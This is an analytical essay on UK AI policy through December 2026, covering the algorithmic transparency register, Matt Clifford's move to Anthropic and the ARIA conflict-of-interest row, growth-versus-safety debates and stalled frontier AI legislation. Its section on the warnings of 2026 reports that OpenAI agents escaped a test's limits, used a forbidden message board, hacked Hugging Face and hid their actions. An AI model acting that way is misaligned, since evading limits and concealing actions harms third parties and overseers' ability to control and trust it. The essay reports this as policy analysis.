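Booth's story of November 2024 was about the register of algorithmic tools, formally the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The register began in 2022 as a voluntary scheme, and in February 2024 the Conservative government announced that it would become compulsory for central departments. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), which sets out the organisations and tools covered, did not appear until 17 December, almost three weeks after Booth's story. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows departments to withhold details that would, for example, help people to cheat a system or hinder the police.

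Departments were slow to comply. By January 2025 the register held 33 records. Luke Charters, a Labour MP, raised this figure with Sarah Munby, then DSIT's most senior civil servant, at the Public Accounts Committee hearing published as *Oral evidence* (2025). She accepted that "there need to be more" and expected about another 20 in February. In May, Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gave a total of 59, of which 53 had appeared in the previous 12 months. Departments had therefore published only six in the scheme's first two years.

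One system missing from the register was "white mail", at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Charters raised it while asking whether AI tools had access to benefit claimants' letters, which often contain medical details. Munby said the system would go on the register but referred him to the DWP about the data. The register is meant for cases like this, because claimants cannot easily challenge how a system handles their letters if they do not know it exists.

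Charters also asked about A-cubed, a DWP pilot meant to help steer jobseekers into work. The department had scrapped it after praising its AI experiments in its annual report. Munby did not know the details, but said officials should close pilots that don't work, and conceded that government occasionally falls into the trap of "AI-ing something to AI it". She was right about closing pilots, but a department that advertises its experiments and then drops them quietly gives outsiders too favourable an idea of how well government AI works.

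The committee reported in March 2025 that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk, and asked DSIT for an update in six months, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted. The publications list for UK Parliament's *Use of AI in Government* (2024) includes a DSIT letter on the recommendations dated 18 November, nearly eight months after the report.

Ordinary administration caused part of the delay. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for getting departments to use the standard, said in the Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit" their records.

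The register had grown to 125 records by April 2026. The *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the government met its target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for all the tools it had identified. That is progress, but the target excluded the many public bodies attached to departments. It also covered only tools that departments had identified as of March 2025, so a department could meet it while using a newer tool that the public knew nothing about.

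Contracts offer only a rough check on the register. Mackenzie-Gray Scott cites a count of more than 1,500 public sector AI contracts, worth £3.35bn, but many will be for local bodies or for software outside the register's scope, so the difference between that count and the number of register entries doesn't show how many entries are missing. The contract records are also incomplete. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that public bodies had not always met their duties to publish, partly because their commercial teams were stretched. He had no exact figure for what government spends on technology. Free arrangements, such as the Google Cloud training, may not appear in spending data.

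### Clifford's job at Anthropic

On 2 September 2026 Clifford announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, where he would lead its work with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, the public research funder, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. Anthropic said he would stay out of any ARIA business involving the company, and that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided procurement and programme spending (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

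Onwurah did not think this was enough. In her letter of 4 September, which the House of Commons published, she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest", since much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked how the government would protect ARIA's independence and its commercially valuable information, and what assessment officials had made before agreeing he could stay. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having him withdraw from particular decisions.

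Clifford had been through such a process before, when he became Starmer's unpaid AI adviser in January 2025. He declared his outside interests and agreed safeguards with DSIT, according to *Matt Clifford*, a written answer by the minister Clark (2025). Democracy for Sale put the number of those interests at almost 500, mainly in technology and AI.

On 7 September Clifford said he would give up the chair so that his new job did not become a distraction. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with the Guardian's report that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Clifford insisted that nobody had asked him to resign, according to openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because public criticism can make a post untenable even if nobody asks the holder to leave.

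The science minister, McDonald (2026), answered for the government in a letter on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards with him in August, under which he would withdraw from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and not use ARIA's information to the company's advantage. McDonald had since agreed that Clifford could stay as chair until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor. openDemocracy gave the interim period as six months, but Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, reports that Clifford also gave the date as 6 November.

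For those two months the department also barred ARIA from agreeing partnerships with Anthropic and required it to report every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. If these conditions were necessary for a two-month handover, it is hard to see why officials had thought a looser arrangement might be enough for a longer period. McDonald described the officials' assessment but did not include it in his letter.

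Clifford could leave the room when ARIA discussed Anthropic, but he would still know what he had learned about other companies, and that conflict is harder to manage. openDemocracy points out that Anthropic had been buying start-ups, and that ARIA's chair would see confidential material about British firms Anthropic might want to acquire. No one has shown that he misused any such material. His job at Anthropic also casts little doubt on the AI Opportunities Action Plan, because he led the review from 22 July to 3 September 2024 (DSIT, 2025), two years before he joined the company.

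The same record lists him as a member of the AI Safety Institute's advisory board, with no end date as of February 2025. He may have left since, but McDonald's letter deals only with ARIA. McDonald did not say which conflicts would be too serious to manage by withdrawing from decisions. He has asked officials to consider how the new business department could handle conflicts of interest better.

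## Expert and campaign opinion: how growth is weighed against safety

Many critics of Labour's AI policy think it puts growth ahead of safety, but they mean different things by safety. The government uses the term to mean preventing and mitigating harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). This broad definition covers both a biased recruitment tool and an AI system that nobody can switch off, and people who worry about one are often not concerned about the other.

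### Present harms, dependence and loss of control

To many campaigners, safety means protecting the people whom AI systems already judge. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by MPs and peers, describes systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The people affected often do not know that AI was involved, so they cannot challenge its use. The committee also found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, although a council or small employer is less able than the developer to find and fix a fault.

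Another worry is dependence on a few companies, since even a tool that treats everyone fairly can leave a department unable to function without its supplier. Kirkwood expects OpenAI's work with the government to favour British start-ups that use its technology, and fears that regulators will lose control over companies embedded in critical public services. This dependence affects safety, though it isn't usually called a safety problem, because a government that relies on a company to run its services will find it harder to fine that company or ban its products, even if they cause harm.

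Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it. The extreme case involves superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds human intellectual abilities. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, wants Britain to outlaw pursuing superintelligence. In his LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, he argued that even developers do not know how to control AI smarter than themselves, and proposed that the AI Security Institute enforce the ban.

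Sobel complicates Kirkwood's dismissal of debates about existential risk as a "bogus" distraction. Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose report is largely about present-day harms and asks for an AI bill. Still, the two causes need different laws, because rules on facial recognition would not constrain a company training a frontier model, and a ban on superintelligence would not help a worker whom software had wrongly flagged. Parliament has limited time, so Kirkwood is right that the causes compete to some extent.

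Sobel thinks a ban on superintelligence need not reduce growth, because specialised AI tools could still thrive. But much of the growth that ministers expect would come from general-purpose models. Companies make those models more useful largely by making them more capable and more autonomous, which is also how they would approach superintelligence. A ban would need to set a threshold for capability or autonomy, and Sobel's article does not propose one.

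### The law Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The Conservatives had been open to binding measures in certain circumstances but had no short-term plans for them, according to a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. In the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, Labour repeated its promise of binding rules but did not list an AI bill. Kyle said he would consult on proposals "shortly". More than a year later he had not done so, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*.

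Ministers planned a short bill that would have required companies to give their models to the AI Security Institute for testing, as Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* explained. Companies were already cooperating with the institute voluntarily, so the bill would have mattered mainly if one refused.

Lawyers had expected the AI bill by the end of 2024. Lewis Silkin's *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025) gave the new date as summer 2025, "if at all". Computing blamed the delay on ministers' fear of a backlash from the Trump administration. Both accounts draw on Guardian reporting from early 2025, which search listings credit to Eleni Courea, not Booth. But a senior Labour source told the Guardian that there were "no hard proposals" for the legislation, so ministers had apparently not decided what they wanted, and pressure from Washington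 cannot be the whole explanation.

Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reported that Kyle then put the bill off for at least another year so that it could cover copyright as well as safety. Adding copyright tied the fairly narrow question of testing frontier models to a bitter dispute over whether AI companies should pay for the writing, music and pictures they train on.

In February 2025, while the bill was being delayed, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Computing's *IT Essentials*, a comment column, linked the new name to a wider retreat from safety, including Britain and the US refusing to sign a declaration at that month's AI summit in Paris. Kirkwood also thought Britain was following Washington. Yet the institute kept testing frontier models, and Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic",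 according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. If the name did reflect new priorities, attention to present harms such as biased decisions probably fell more than attention to loss of control, because present harms fit less easily under "security".

### Whether growth depends on safety

Ministers deny that they have to choose between growth and safety. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they presented protecting people from AI's risks as part of using the technology for "good growth". MPs made the argument more fully in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They reasoned that the economy will benefit only if AI spreads widely, that it will not spread if people distrust it, and that recent incidents have damaged trust. They said AI could make the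 economy up to £400bn larger after ten years, the same figure Clifford had given for 2030.

The argument works well for everyday uses of AI but less well for the risk of losing control of it. A hospital has good reason not to buy a diagnostic tool that performs worse for some ethnic groups, so rules that forced developers to fix such faults could increase sales. But the risk of superintelligence is unlikely to deter an office manager from buying software to draft letters, and the reason to guard against that risk is the size of the possible harm, regardless of the effect on adoption. Trust is also a poor substitute for safety, since a government can increase trust through reassuring publicity without making the products any safer.

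Ministers gave safety less prominence when they launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Debbie Heywood, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, thought the government's January 2025 response "downplays risk and focuses on the positive". She added that the government had acknowledged the plan's focus on productivity over safety, and that the documents did cover regulation and assurance. Her criticism is therefore about emphasis, and it is fair. That emphasis would matter less if the separate frontier AI law she still expected that year had followed.

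### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped the limits on a test. They communicated through a message board they were not supposed to use and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Rough adds that they took steps to conceal what they were doing. This can be seen as a loss of control even by people who don't believe in superintelligence, and it makes Kirkwood's "bogus", written a year earlier, harder to defend.

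Onwurah wrote to Narayan about the incident on 4 September, in a letter that was also about Clifford's job at Anthropic. According to the House of Commons, she asked what the incident meant for Britain's safety framework, whether companies had to report such incidents, how confident ministers were in developers' testing, and whether the government was considering new legal requirements. The business committee later listed the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

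Ministers responded on 12 October with a written statement to MPs, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. In it, Narayan (2026) said that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their products, and announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. In a press release the same day, he told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". But OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, so a rule about release would not have stopped them. The business committee's list of gaps was more relevant because it included weak controls on what developers do with models before releasing them.

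On 26 November a cyberattack hit the DWP, which took its online benefit and pension services down as a precaution, though payments continued. Four days later Burnham told the Commons liaison committee that the attack had been "enabled using AI tools", which AFP also reported in Digital Journal's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) made the weaker claim that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" the use of AI. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, noted that Burnham had not explained whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The government had found no evidence that anyone had taken personal data.

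At the same hearing, Burnham warned that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. The DWP attack does not support that warning, because criminals can use AI to break into a computer system without anyone losing control of the AI. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) quotes better evidence, a letter to the prime minister from two directors of the AI Security Institute. They wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. They also thought clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only once it was under way. If so, ministers cannot wait for proof before acting, but people outside the companies will also struggle to test the warning.

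In *Andy Burnham's Government Must Start Putting People Before AI Firms*, Bacciarelli (2026) of Human Rights Watch drew a different lesson from the attack. She argued that the government had been slow to recognise some AI threats and should now deal with the broader harms AI causes in Britain. The attack supports part of her case, since claimants could not record their earnings online for nearly a week, but better cyber defences would have helped them more than rules on biased algorithms.

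### Where legislation stands in December 2026

Britain still has no law on frontier AI. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make rules on AI safety, chiefly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but according to Rough they had not used these powers by mid-October. Burnham responded to the DWP attack mostly with reviews, money and diplomacy. He wants other countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

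The nearest thing to a frontier law is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers tabled on 19 October. Descriptions of it differ widely. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned of broad powers to inspect developers anywhere in the world, test their models and penalise those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an attempt to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. The scope of the powers will depend heavily on that later legislation. They would also reach AI companies indirectly, for example when a developer becomes a critical supplier to an energy company that uses its model. At the end of November the government was still promising to pass the bill.

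Narayan had told Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centres to build one and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put the legal claim to John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating it. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. British copyright law also would not stop a company from training a model abroad and offering it in Britain. The rest of Narayan's argument fits poorly with the growth agenda, because the government is trying to build the data centres he said Britain lacked.

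Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, has given a more serious reason for not legislating. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reported on 7 December that Reynolds thought a British law could cut the country off from the newest models. Dependence on foreign companies therefore affects safety directly, because ministers are reluctant to regulate suppliers they cannot replace. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union. The EU has a general AI law and Britain does not, so the four-point gap gives a rough idea of how much regulation might restrict access to models. The effect looks modest, though losing even one leading model for a few months could matter a great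 deal to people defending computer systems.

Reynolds's argument also applies less to the bill Labour first had in mind than to a broad AI law. Companies already let the institute test their models, and few seem likely to leave Britain because the law required it. But they might share less if the institute had powers over them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The business committee wants to protect voluntary cooperation, but points out that it does not guarantee access to models before release.

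### Booth's framing and the Guardian's interests

Only one of Booth's six headlines on the growth agenda contains the word "risk", and it is about cutting costs in Whitehall. The headline on access to ministers mentions child safety, but none mentions any other kind of safety. None is about loss of control or the promised AI bill. This is weak evidence, because editors often write headlines, and stories about growth are a poor guide to how much he has written about frontier AI.

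Kirkwood repeated two objections from Booth's OpenAI story. They suggest that, at least in that story, the case against the deal was partly about accountability, though she may have repeated only the objections that suited her argument.

It takes a survey, or at least a count, to find out how common a quoted critic's objection is. Sobel cites more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties who support binding regulation of the most powerful AI. That is a substantial group, though the Commons alone has 650 members. Even a large majority could be wrong, but people can check some opinions directly, for example by comparing Buyers's view of copyright with the law.

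The Guardian has commercial interests in this debate. Newspapers want AI companies to pay for the articles they train on, and in December 2024 the government proposed a copyright exception that would make it easier to use published material. In February 2025 the paper's parent company, Guardian Media Group, announced a partnership with OpenAI that makes its journalism available in ChatGPT. When Booth covered OpenAI's agreement with the government five months later, he was writing about his employer's business partner. These interests conflict, since the paper gains from strict copyright rules but also from good relations with a company that pays for its work. Booth's story evidently still included criticism of the agreement, but one story is not enough to tell whether commercial interests affected the Guardian's coverage more widely.
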